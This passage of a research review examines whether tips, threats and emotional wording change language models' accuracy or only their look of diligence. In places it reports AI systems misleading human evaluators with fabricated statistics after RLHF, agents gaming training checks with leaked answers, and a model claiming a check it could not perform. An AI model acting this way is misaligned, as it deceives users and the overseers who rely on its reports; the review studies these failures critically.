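| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models, and spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF.

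Some of the changes in the reading task look like visible diligence. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. In the programming task, the programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and wrong ones could pass all of the tests that evaluators wrote. The programming reward was an automatic check of two easy tests, so those results show the effect of too weak a check, not a preference for careful-looking work.

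The reading results depend on serious problems in the training set-up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The policy saw only a short part of it, which they estimate was not enough to determine the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models had no means of checking whether it had. Training could still make the policy's arguments sound more plausible.

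Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model that could read the whole passage, gave the passage to the reward model too, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the missing-text problems back into the new set-up, accuracy was close to chance. They repeated only the version with the general reward model and didn't rerun the human evaluation, so their results don't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

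The two studies are consistent if training improves correctness when the reward can detect it and persuasiveness when it can't. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues report that training on correctness itself made answers more accurate and made the wrong ones mislead people far less often. For incentive prompts, this suggests that premise 5 may hold for some tasks and fail for others. A preference for diligence is most likely to produce empty diligence on questions where neither the rater nor the reward model could check the answer during training.

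### Route (c): stakes as a sign of scrutiny

The formula for the best policy treats every prompt separately. If adding a tip to a prompt doesn't raise the reward for diligence or change the reference model's answers, the formula predicts no incentive effect. But a real policy is one network that answers every prompt, so what it learns on one kind of prompt can carry over to another.

Suppose the training prompts include casual questions and professional ones, such as a request to check a contract or a dose. The reward model scores elaborate answers 0.2 points higher than simpler ones on the casual questions and 1.0 point higher on the professional ones, perhaps because expert raters read those answers closely. The policy could learn a separate habit for each subject, or a more general rule that answers should be elaborate when the prompt's wording suggests that someone will examine them.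 Under the general rule, a user who adds "my career depends on this" to a casual question might get an answer as elaborate as one about a contract, even if the reward model scores the elaborate answer only 0.2 points higher on that prompt.

The policy "learns" that stakes signal scrutiny only in the sense that training strengthens a link between language about stakes in the prompt and a style of answer. The model need not have any belief about who will check the work.

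The evidence for route (c) is indirect. Cahyono and Subramanian found a direction in a model's activations that is the kind of shared feature this route needs, if it reflects stakes rather than topic. But their finding can't show whether reinforcement learning linked that feature to diligence. To test the route, a researcher would have to reward diligence on one set of serious prompts, leave tips and threats out of training, and check whether tips and threats had a larger effect after training than before.

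Scrutiny doesn't have to lead to diligence, either. Shapira and colleagues also tested prompts in which the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The reward models favoured giving in slightly more often after this challenge than after a tentative suggestion. A policy trained on such rewards might respond to pressure by changing a correct answer rather than checking it more carefully.

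Route (c) predicts that the kind of incentive should matter. A warning that an expert will check every line is a much clearer sign of scrutiny than an offer of \$20, so it should have a larger effect on how careful the answer looks. Under route (a), which incentive has the larger effect would depend on how the reward model scores answers to each prompt, and under route (b), on how much the reference model's answers to each prompt vary. Finding no stakes interaction in a reward model would rule out route (a) for that model, but the policy trained on it could still respond to a tip through route (b) or (c).

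## Whether incentive prompts make answers more correct

The belief that incentive prompts make language models more accurate goes back largely to July 2023, when Li and colleagues published EmotionPrompt, a method of adding emotional sentences to prompts. They reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on another, but both figures come from picking the best of 11 sentences after seeing the results. The average gains across all 11 are much smaller. Most later studies of tips, threats and emotional wording have also found only small average changes, in either direction.

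### The best of eleven sentences

Li and colleagues tested six models on 24 fairly simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or making a word plural, and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench, a collection meant to be beyond most language models of the time. They ran each task with the original prompt and with each of the 11 additions. Only two of the additions mention stakes. One is the sentence about the user's career, and the other calls the task vital to that career but adds a request for a confidence score and a brief explanation. The rest are requests for a confidence score, challenges to the model's certainty ("You'd better be sure") or general encouragement ("Take pride in your work and give it your best").

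The table shows scores averaged over the six models. Simple tasks are scored by the percentage of right answers, and harder tasks on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is expert level. Some runs used prompts written by a program instead of a person, and some included five worked examples.

| Tasks | Prompt written by | Original prompt | Average of 11 additions | Best of 11 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
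| Simple, no examples | Person | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Simple, no examples | Program | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 |
| Simple, five examples | Person | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| Simple, five examples | Program | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 |
| Harder, no examples | Person | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| Harder, no examples | Program | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The best addition to the original prompt gives an average relative gain of 8.00% over the four simple rows and 115% over the two harder ones, which are the figures in the paper's abstract. The average addition gives gains of 2.2% and 61%. Almost all of the 61% comes from the last row, where the score more than doubled but reached only 5.20 out of 100.

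Picking the best of 11 additions raises the score even if none of them has any effect. If chance alone gave a model's 11 scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would beat the average by about 3.2 points, and the gap in the first row is 3.3. Some of that gap may be real, because the additions ask for different things. A researcher could check by choosing the best addition on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, or by comparing the best addition with the best of 11 neutral rewordings of the original prompt.

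The results for individual models are also less consistent than the paper claims. On simple tasks without examples, the added sentences, on average, helped three models and hurt three, including GPT-4, whose accuracy fell from 80.75% to 78.96%. The best evidence for a real effect comes from the runs with five worked examples and a human-written prompt, where the added sentences, on average, helped all six models, with a mean gain of 2.05 points. But the study had no control with a neutral sentence, so perhaps any extra sentence would have had the same effect.

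The career sentence did best on the simple tasks but poorly on BIG-Bench, where the longer addition that asks for reasons did best. So on the harder tasks, where care should matter most, the most successful addition explicitly asked for some of the extra work.

Li and colleagues also tested three models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Other language models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The paper reports average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness. These figures match the percentage-point gains from picking the best addition separately for each model and each measure. The most truthful addition was never the most informative one. Averaged over all 11 additions, truthfulness rose by about 3 points and informativeness fell by about 5.

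The career sentence raised ChatGPT's share of true answers from 75% to 83% and its share of informative answers from 53% to 66%, which looks like a real improvement. For Vicuna, a small open model, the share of true answers rose from 77% to 97%, but the share of informative ones fell from 32% to zero. An answer that makes no claims contains nothing false, so Vicuna's gain in truthfulness did not help users who had a question.

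### Tips and threats on hard questions

The most thorough test of threats and tips on hard questions comes from the Wharton School, where Meincke and colleagues compared eight wordings with a plain prompt on five models. They used the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times with each wording, giving 4,950 answers per wording on GPQA Diamond and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

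Of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark, 5 were statistically significant on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro. Chance alone should produce about two in each set, so the wording had some effect. But 14 of the 15 significant differences involved the two Gemini models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had none in 32 comparisons.

The most striking differences have explanations other than effort. One prompt was an email warning that the model would be shut down unless it was right in all 100 trials. Accuracy dropped sharply on MMLU-Pro for both Gemini models because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. The prompt about a mother's cancer treatment produced the largest gain, nearly 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro. That prompt tells the model to finish the task fully, calls it an expert, and mentions a predecessor who was killed for not validating their work.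 Any of these details might have led the model to check its answer.

The simpler wordings had little effect on accuracy. Even the career sentence, which had a statistically significant effect for Gemini 2.0 Flash on GPQA, changed accuracy by only 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.5). With an interval that wide, the study could easily have missed an average effect of one or two points, but probably not one of five.

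Accuracy on individual questions changed much more. On GPQA, the largest gain was 36 points and the largest loss was 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gain was 28 points and the largest loss was 35. Chance could explain changes this large for one model. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 attempts has a standard deviation of 14 points, and the study allows thousands of such comparisons.

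However, 25 attempts can only produce changes in steps of 4 points, and 35 isn't a multiple of 4, so the published figures may pool the answers of all five models. If they do, each wording had 125 attempts, the standard deviation of a change is at most 6.3 points, and chance would almost never produce a change of 36. That would mean some wordings help or hurt on particular questions. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which, so a user can't exploit the effect by choosing a particular threat.

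### Emotional wording without a reward

Two studies from 2026 tested expressions of feeling, most of which contain no promise or threat, so they are evidence about emotional wording in general more than about incentives. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six tests, in subjects from arithmetic to medicine and social situations. One of the fear sentences came closest to stating what was at stake: "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here."

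Most changes in accuracy were small. On the maths problems of GSM8K, for which the paper publishes exact figures, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.45 across the 24 combinations of four models and six emotions. The models were already right on 94 to 95% of these problems, so they had little room to improve. Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy much more, by up to 7.8 points, although some of the paraphrases may have garbled the problem. Stronger wording made little difference on medical questions, where "I am extremely afraid" had much the same effect as "I am afraid". The results varied most on questions about social situations, but no emotion was consistently best.

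The researchers then trained a small network to read each question and choose one of the six emotions for it, using data on which emotions had led to right answers on other questions. On five tests, the network matched or beat the average score from using the same emotion for every question. The researchers conclude that emotional wording carries a weak signal that depends on the question. This is some evidence that the changes on single questions are partly predictable. But when a model is close to undecided, any change in the prompt may change its answer. The study didn't include a network that chose among six unemotional sentences, which might have done equally well.

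Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, tested joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity on GPT-4o mini. Relative changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.1% to a gain of 2.2%, and the paper concludes that positive emotions make answers more accurate. The baseline scores undermine this conclusion, because prompts without any emotional addition scored between 89% and 93% across comparisons, a spread of 4 points, while the largest gain from an emotion was 2 points. The researchers ran no significance tests and acknowledge that the small differences may mean nothing.

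The model also judged whether its feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems was more positive with the emotional sentence or without it. For maths solutions, the feedback was more positive 73% of the time with encouragement written by the model, but only 48% of the time with encouragement written by people. Tone may therefore shift much more than accuracy, but the size of the shift depends on who wrote the prompt, and the model that judged the tone had also written most of the prompts and all of the feedback.

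### Pay, and whether a model has effort to vary

Belotti and colleagues offered 23 models money outright. Each model did eight tasks 20 times per prompt, so the half-point gap between the prompt that promised a bonus (68.6%) and the one that said there was no pay (68.1%) is about 18 answers out of 3,680. Judging by the standard errors in their regression, the true difference could be anything from about 1 point in favour of no pay to 2 points in favour of the bonus. Several p-values in the paper's tables are greater than 1, which is impossible. The conclusion doesn't depend on those p-values, though, because the estimated effects are so small compared with their standard errors.

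The bonus also made no difference when the model was cast as a human participant, with accuracy at 68.6% with and without it. Gains for some models could have cancelled out losses for others, so the researchers also checked each combination of model and task. Most differences were within 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20, with no pattern by model or task.

On half of the tasks, the models had little room to improve. With the neutral prompt, they solved every addition problem and averaged at least 90% on three other tasks. They did badly on Sudoku (25.0%), counting zeros in a grid (27.2%) and copying strings of symbols (37.0%). But the tasks were given as images, and longer reasoning can't correct the error when a model has misread the grid.

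The researchers also limited each output to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning tokens, and marked longer outputs wrong. If a bonus led a model to check a Sudoku twice, the model might have reached the right solution and still run out of tokens. Gains on some runs could then be offset in the average by losses on others.

Belotti and colleagues explain the null result by claiming that models have no effort to vary. One objection is that longer outputs take more computation. The paper's own methods also make the claim hard to accept. Its cost formula counts output tokens separately for each run because the number can vary. For models with adaptive reasoning, the researchers set the reasoning effort to "high", which would be pointless if the amount of computation were fixed.

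It could still be true, more narrowly, that offering 50 cents doesn't change how much a model computes. The paper doesn't test this, because it compares accuracy across the pay conditions but not token counts. Accuracy could be equal because the model did the same amount of computation or because extra computation didn't help.

A pilot study with fictional money had a more encouraging result. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) asked three models to predict whether six other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. In one condition, the three models only made predictions. In the other, they also bet the fictional money on each prediction and were told to maximise their balance. Their predictions were 81.5% accurate with betting and 79.1% accurate without it (p = 0.089, nine runs per condition).

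The difference between rounds suggests that the money itself didn't make the betting models more accurate. If the prospect of winning had made them more careful, they should have done better from the start, but in the first of four rounds they were less accurate than the other group, at 75.3% against 79.4%. They moved ahead only after feedback. Both groups learned after each round which predictions had been right, but the betting models also saw their wins and losses. Choosing a stake for each prediction may also have helped, since it requires models to judge their confidence and a plain yes or no doesn't.

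### Appearance and accuracy in the same answers

Premise 5 compares two changes, so the most relevant experiments measure both in the same outputs. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They ran pairs of prompts at medium and high reasoning depth and used automatic checks for accuracy, hedging and length. Four of their six scenarios use problems with a single right answer, such as converting a number to another base or finding the day of the week.

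In each row below, the first wording is the one that produced longer reasoning.

| Wordings compared | Runs per wording at each setting | Extra reasoning, characters (medium / high) | Change in accuracy, points (medium / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-like, asks for steps; casual, asks for the answer only | 50 | 363 / 296 | +2 / +12 |
| "Your reasoning will be reviewed", asks for steps; asks for a brief answer only | 24 | 1,296 / 1,111 | −4.2 / +8.3 |
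| Exam-like heading in Urdu, asks for steps; casual English | 24 | 493 / 145 | +8.3 / −12.5 |
| Praise for caution; praise for competence | 24 | 547 / 546 | 0 / +12.5 |

Reasoning grew in all eight comparisons, while accuracy rose in five, fell in two and stayed the same in one. In the first scenario, how much reasoning grew on a problem was only weakly correlated with how much accuracy improved on it (0.07 at medium depth and 0.27 at high). Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the wording changed the style of the answers much more than the model's ability to solve the problems.

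That fits premise 5, but the samples are too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Across the eight comparisons, the wordings with longer reasoning gave 10 more right answers in 244 runs, or about 4 points. The 95% interval runs from about −4 to +12 points, though pooling such different prompts is crude.

The first three rows also aren't tests of incentives, because one prompt asks for steps and the other asks for none, so a model that writes more is following instructions. It is also unclear what was measured as reasoning, since the paper's main text describes it as hidden reasoning in several places but the appendix defines it as visible steps. In the first scenario, the measured reasoning was shorter at high depth than at medium depth, although one would expect it to be longer.

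The code-repair scenario has the clearest case of presentation improving while content stayed the same. At high depth, all 19 answers to the exam-like prompt had the required format, compared with 14 of 19 for the casual one. For each prompt, 8 of the 19 answers passed the check of the repair's content. That check only searched the text for patterns and never ran the code, so it may have misclassified some repairs.

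The citation scenario is less useful because the two prompts had different standards. The first required exactly three DOIs, the identifiers that publishers assign to papers, and the model provided them in 35% of runs at medium depth and 25% at high. The second allowed the model to admit uncertainty, which counted as correct, so the score was 100% even though about three quarters of the answers contained no DOI. Even the DOIs that passed under the first prompt may have been invented, since the check accepted any text in the form of a DOI.

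The closest test of an incentive compares two prompts, one praising careful hedging when uncertain and the other praising confident, concise answers. At high depth, 19 of 24 runs gave correct answers with the first prompt (0.792) and 16 of 24 with the second (0.667), a difference of only three answers.

If the wording made no difference, a gap of three or more answers in either direction would occur about half the time (p = 0.52). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −12 to +37 points, so praising caution could have lowered accuracy or raised it a great deal. Detecting a real difference of 12.5 points with 80% probability would take about 195 runs of each prompt. At medium depth, both prompts gave 15 right answers out of 24, although the difference in reasoning length was about the same.

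The comparison also lacked a neutral version of the same request. Even if the gap at high depth is real, we therefore can't tell whether caution helped or praise for quick confidence made the model careless.

The paper emphasizes more the drop in wrong answers given without a hedge, from 8 with praise for competence to 4 with praise for caution. These counts fit only the high setting, where there were 8 and 5 wrong answers in total. The drop of four therefore consists of the three extra right answers already counted and one wrong answer that the model hedged or refused. The model hedged four answers in all under praise for caution, so at least three of the hedged answers were right, about as many as if it had hedged at random.

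A user might not have seen those hedges. Every answer under praise for caution also passed a check that it contained only the final result, so the hedging words were in the reasoning unless the two checks contradict each other. With praise for caution, the reasoning was longer but the visible answers were shorter, so anyone who judged care by the visible answer would have seen less of it.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have taught the model to associate signs of an exam with longer and more cautious answers. This is close to route (c) in the account of training, but they tested only the finished model, so they can't show where the association came from.

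### What short answers leave open

Together, these studies make it unlikely that a fixed tip or threat substantially raises average accuracy across models on short questions with known answers. They don't rule out a gain of a point or two, a larger effect on a particular model, or gains on some questions that are offset by losses on others. They also don't show that incentive prompts change appearance more than correctness, because most of them asked for a letter, a number or a short string, which leaves little room for visible diligence. Extra checking can improve such an answer only if it would otherwise have been wrong.

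The same small improvement could have a larger effect on longer work. Suppose a model writes a report with 20 figures, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. All 20 will be right 36% of the time. If a remark about stakes led the model to catch half of its errors, all 20 would be right 60% of the time, a gain of 24 points. On a question that asks for only one of those figures, accuracy would rise from 95% to 97.5%, and most of these studies could have missed a gain of 2.5 points.

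Extra length can also add errors. If the remark led the model to add 10 figures without checking any of them, the share of reports without an error would fall from 36% to 21%. The tipping test that produced longer answers didn't measure whether the code was right, so it can't show which of these happened.

The best experiment on open-ended writing used language models to judge quality. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translate Chinese into English. Every prompt described a competition in which the winning entry would fund treatment at a children's hospital. Half of the prompts also stressed that the competition was important and that it was necessary to do well. Excluding ties, judges that weren't shown this exhortation preferred the text written with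 it 76.8% of the time.

Offering a reward, by contrast, had almost no effect. Zhou and Ackerman first had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, to learn how it ranked them. They then promised that a winning text would bring about either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome. The judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Offering a preferred outcome was also no better than offering none. Perhaps mentioning a competition had already made every prompt seem important, so a better prize added nothing.

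This is the strongest sign so far that telling a model a task matters can change its work, but it isn't a test of correctness. The exhortation also included a direct demand for good performance. It lengthened the incident reports by an average of 66 words and the essays by 17, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. The judges saw only the task and the two texts, so they could reward a more specific account of an incident without knowing whether the details were true.

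The effect was smallest in translation, where the source text limits what a writer can add. Judges preferred translations produced with the exhortation in the prompt 61.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for essays. These translations were more fluent and more clearly structured, but a fluent translation can still be inaccurate.

On some tasks, a threat can make answers less correct by discouraging a model from declining. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) had models label facts about people from passages that didn't contain enough evidence, so the right label was "cannot determine". When a threat about evaluation was added, GPT-5.6 Luna declined to give a definite label in 49.8% of cases, down from 67.7%. A penalty for mistakes should make a model decline more often if it weighs that penalty against its confidence.

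The paper's explanation is that a model can recall facts about well-known people, and that those facts are nearly always true. A prompt that demands accuracy may then lead the model to give the remembered fact instead of reporting that the passage doesn't contain it. The labels were wrong for the task because the passage didn't support them, but a researcher checking them against an encyclopedia would have marked most of them right.

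## Reasoning models and agents, whose checking is hidden or only claimed

A reward model can score the elaborate answer of 79 days above the plain, correct answer of 80, but a verifiable reward can't. Developers use verifiable rewards to train reasoning models, which generate reasoning tokens before they answer. Under these rewards, headings and assurances don't raise the score, and a remark about the user's career doesn't change it, because the correct answer is still 80 days.

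This removes the direct reward for looking careful, but some pressure towards length can remain. Under the formula for the best policy, two right answers to the same prompt keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. Elaborate answers can still become more common if they are right more often, for example because the extra length helps with the calculation. Suppose the reference model writes elaborate and plain answers equally often, and 80% of the elaborate ones are right but only 60% of the plain ones. If training eliminated every wrong answer, 57% of the remaining answers would be elaborate.

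If the training problems that mentioned high stakes also tended to be the hard ones, the policy could similarly learn to reason for longer whenever a prompt sounds serious. This would be route (c) with an automatic check in place of the reward model. A tip or threat would then lead to more computation, whether or not the answer looked more careful.

A model can also pick up its style elsewhere. Developers may still train its final answers on preferences, since automatic checks can't grade tasks such as writing a letter of condolence. The model could also pick up the style from other models. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model on many automatically checked tasks, then having it imitate more than 40 teacher models. If raters' preferences had shaped any of those teachers, the new model could have inherited the style without being trained on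 any preference data.

Automatic checks have a similar problem, because a program can pass a test without doing what the test is meant to check, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task. DeepSeek reports that its agents frequently tried to game the checks during training, in some cases by obtaining leaked answers from a service that distributes software packages.

### Where a check can take place

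A model with access to a computer could check the number of days from 14 March to 2 June by counting them again in its reasoning tokens or by running a line of code that subtracts one date from the other. It could write "I have double-checked this result" in its visible answer whether or not it had done either.

Raters who see only a model's final answer can reward its claim to have checked its work, but they can't directly reward checking in its hidden reasoning. A habit learned in the answer might still spread to the reasoning, because the same network generates both. An action such as running code leaves a record, and anyone with that record can compare the checks a model claimed with the checks it performed.

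### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Reasoning tokens often look like careful deliberation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that deliberation affects the answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, cut off the reasoning at various points, and tried to predict the final answer from the reasoning before each cut.

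Boppana and colleagues predicted the model's answer in three ways. A probe, which is a small trained classifier, predicted it from the model's activations. Forced answering made the model choose an option immediately. A second language model read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer. If the probe can identify the answer long before the second model can, the text leaves out something the activations already contain. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

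On MMLU-Redux, whose questions cover 57 subjects and mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from early on, and the reader caught up later. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the reader rose. A difference of 0 would mean that the activations and the text gained information at the same rate.

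| Model | Difference on MMLU-Redux | Difference on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1 fits the paper's division between easy and hard questions very well. GPT-OSS fits it less well, because its difference on hard questions was still about half as large as on easy ones.

One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

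A check can be worthwhile even when it changes nothing, so what looks like theatre here may still be real checking. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill twice usually gets the same total, but the second addition is still a real check. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. The rest of the reasoning therefore added little accuracy on these questions, and probe errors may explain part of the small loss.

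The backtracking results are stronger evidence that some of the deliberation is real. The researchers had a language model label every step in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. Such steps made up 2.0% of the total in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout, and 4.5% in other responses. If the model had learned to insert "wait, let me reconsider" purely for effect, there would be no obvious reason for it to do so more often when its answer was less settled.

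The paper's abstract goes further, stating that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. A ratio of about two to one doesn't support that. The confident responses made up 215 of the 522 in this test. If they contained as many reasoning steps on average as the others, they would account for almost a quarter of all the backtracking and reconsidering. The results on timing were mixed. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often shortly after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this pattern did not appear on GPQA Diamond.

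In some cases, though, the written reconsideration does seem to track a real change. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer that is correct for Python 2, with confidence reaching 90%. The model then considered the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same point.

Boppana and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct results encourages reasoning that is relevant and mostly true but doesn't ensure that it is brief. If so, a model can produce long, careful-looking reasoning without any rater having preferred it, so such reasoning is weak evidence for a reward-model bias. The study didn't test a preference-trained reward model or vary the stakes in the prompt.

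### Checks that look the same and do different things

Reading the reasoning may not reveal which checks mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step by having the model continue from that point 50 times. They called the effect of a step its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the share of continuations from s that reach the model's original final answer, and Q(s, a) is that share after a is added. If 52% of continuations reach that answer before a step and 94% after it, the step's advantage is 0.42.

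Those are the approximate figures for one step in a geometry problem, where the model suspected an error in a point's coordinates and found a wrong sign. An earlier step in the same response, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again," had no measurable effect. A rater who wanted to reward careful checking could reasonably have credited both steps.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the steps that changed the probability by more than 10 points, which made up only 1.8% of steps in the main test. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum achievable given the sampling error in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20% of it when the answer was right, so even they had trouble telling which steps had led to a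 correct answer.

A step can have a low advantage and still be necessary for the answer. If a model almost always computes an intermediate sum correctly, its expected success already accounts for that sum, so writing it down adds almost nothing to the measure. The same is true of a routine check that the model would nearly always perform. Judges who called such steps important may have been right in the everyday sense of the word.

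The same point makes one of the paper's conclusions doubtful. Turning on thinking mode in a small model raised the share of responses already likely to succeed at the first step from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that more problems were effectively solved before the response began. But their method lets the model keep reasoning after the first step, so a high figure could mean only that the reasoning reliably works. Boppana and colleagues' forced answering avoids this problem because it stops the reasoning and makes the model answer.

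In another test, Du and colleagues added a suggested verdict to questions about who was in the wrong in everyday disputes. The share of responses with at least one step that changed the likely answer fell from 58% to 15%, although the model still wrote out its reasoning. The result shows that extra words in a prompt can settle an answer in advance, so that the written reasoning has little effect on it, though the test used a suggestion rather than an incentive.

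These experiments used small Qwen models, mostly on mathematics. The judges were language models that Du and colleagues had prompted or trained to estimate importance. The judges' failures show that text is an unreliable guide to which checks matter, but they don't show that reward models give high scores to checks that don't matter.

### When longer reasoning makes recall worse

Longer reasoning doesn't always help a model recall a fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, which had no access to outside sources, on three sets of factual questions. They increased reasoning by raising each model's effort setting or token budget, or by adding "Wait" when the model was about to stop.

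For most models, accuracy didn't rise consistently with more reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. The main exceptions were GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B on questions that also required several steps of inference, where they gained 3 to 5% between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort. These results concern the benefit of adding more thinking, and Zhao and colleagues note that some thinking can still be better than none.

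More reasoning often led to more wrong answers because the models declined fewer questions. Most models had instructions to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". On one test, 95% of GPT-OSS-20B's new wrong answers at higher effort were on questions it had declined at lower effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers with more reasoning, but about 93% of that improvement came from declining more questions rather than getting them right.

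In one example, GPT-OSS-20B mentioned a check it could not perform. It was trying to recall when a computer scientist had received an honour, and wrote that "maybe" it was 2005, which was wrong. It then added "We can check his CV..." and moved towards being "fairly sure" of 2005, although it had no access to a CV and had gained no new information.

An incentive prompt that lengthened a model's reasoning could have the same effect on recall questions, producing more text and more attempts but no better knowledge. Extra reasoning can help more on problems where the model can work out the answer. The study used models from 2025 and didn't test incentives, so the size of any such effect in current models is uncertain.

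### Setting the effort with a number

Developers now let users directly control how much a model reasons. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the control is a line at the start of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The line gives a reasoning effort from 1 to 100, with a note that higher values request more thorough reasoning.

Like an incentive prompt, this line leaves the task unchanged. It works because DeepSeek tied it to a reward during training. Each response lost points for the reasoning tokens it used, and the loss per token was smaller at higher effort:

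length reward = −min(C, k(b) · ℓ / L)

k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here b is the effort number, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C is the largest penalty a response can receive. The penalty rate is k₀ at b_min, the lowest effort used in training, and τ controls how quickly that rate falls as effort rises. Training compared responses only with others at the same effort level.

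As an invented example, let b_min and τ both be 25, k₀ be 0.1 and L be 10,000 tokens, with 1 point for a right answer. The penalty for an extra 10,000 tokens is then 0.100 points at effort 25, 0.037 at 50, 0.014 at 75 and 0.005 at 100. If those tokens would raise the chance of a right answer by 2 percentage points, they would add an average of 0.02 points before the penalty. Using them would therefore raise the expected score at effort 75 or 100 but lower it at 25 or 50.

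Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight demanding tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, and success on a set of programming tasks from 66.0% to 74.2%. The higher setting used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Most of the gain came before the top of the range. On agent tasks, the last step to 100 made runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and improved results only marginally.

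This is good evidence for one part of the hypothesis, that training can make a model do more or less work in response to words in the prompt if the reward depends on those words. Route (a) requires the same kind of dependence. But DeepSeek deliberately built this one into a formula, and it affects how much the model reasons rather than how the answer looks.

That formula has no term for the sentence "This is very important to my career." The sentence could have an effect if the model had learned to treat it like a higher effort number, but nothing in the training described guarantees this. Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 added 9.2 points of accuracy, whereas Belotti and colleagues' 50-cent bonus added 0.1. The models and tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but anyone who wants more reasoning has good reason to try the effort setting before offering a tip.

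### Higher stakes with less reasoning

*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) should have found longer reasoning at higher stakes if models always respond that way. The researchers asked 21 language models to act as managers and assign projects to a person or an AI system. Each project came with the expected difference in accuracy between the two and a figure for how much the person would enjoy the work. The researchers labelled the same 315 combinations as low, medium or high stakes.

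Of the ten models whose reasoning tokens could be counted, nine used fewer at high stakes than at low stakes, and Gemini 4 used more. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer when the prompt praised caution.

The likely explanation is that high stakes made the decision easier. All ten models used more tokens when accuracy and enjoyment pointed to different workers. A manager has to weigh one against the other at low stakes, but at high stakes the choices of 11 of the 21 models implied that they would favour the more accurate worker in any such conflict, so they would have little to weigh.

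The stakes also applied to the project rather than to the model's answer. The token counts came from an exploratory analysis, and the models could give only one of two answers, so the study didn't measure visible diligence. Still, the result in nine of ten models is enough to reject a general rule that the word "stakes" makes reasoning longer.

### What agents check and what they claim

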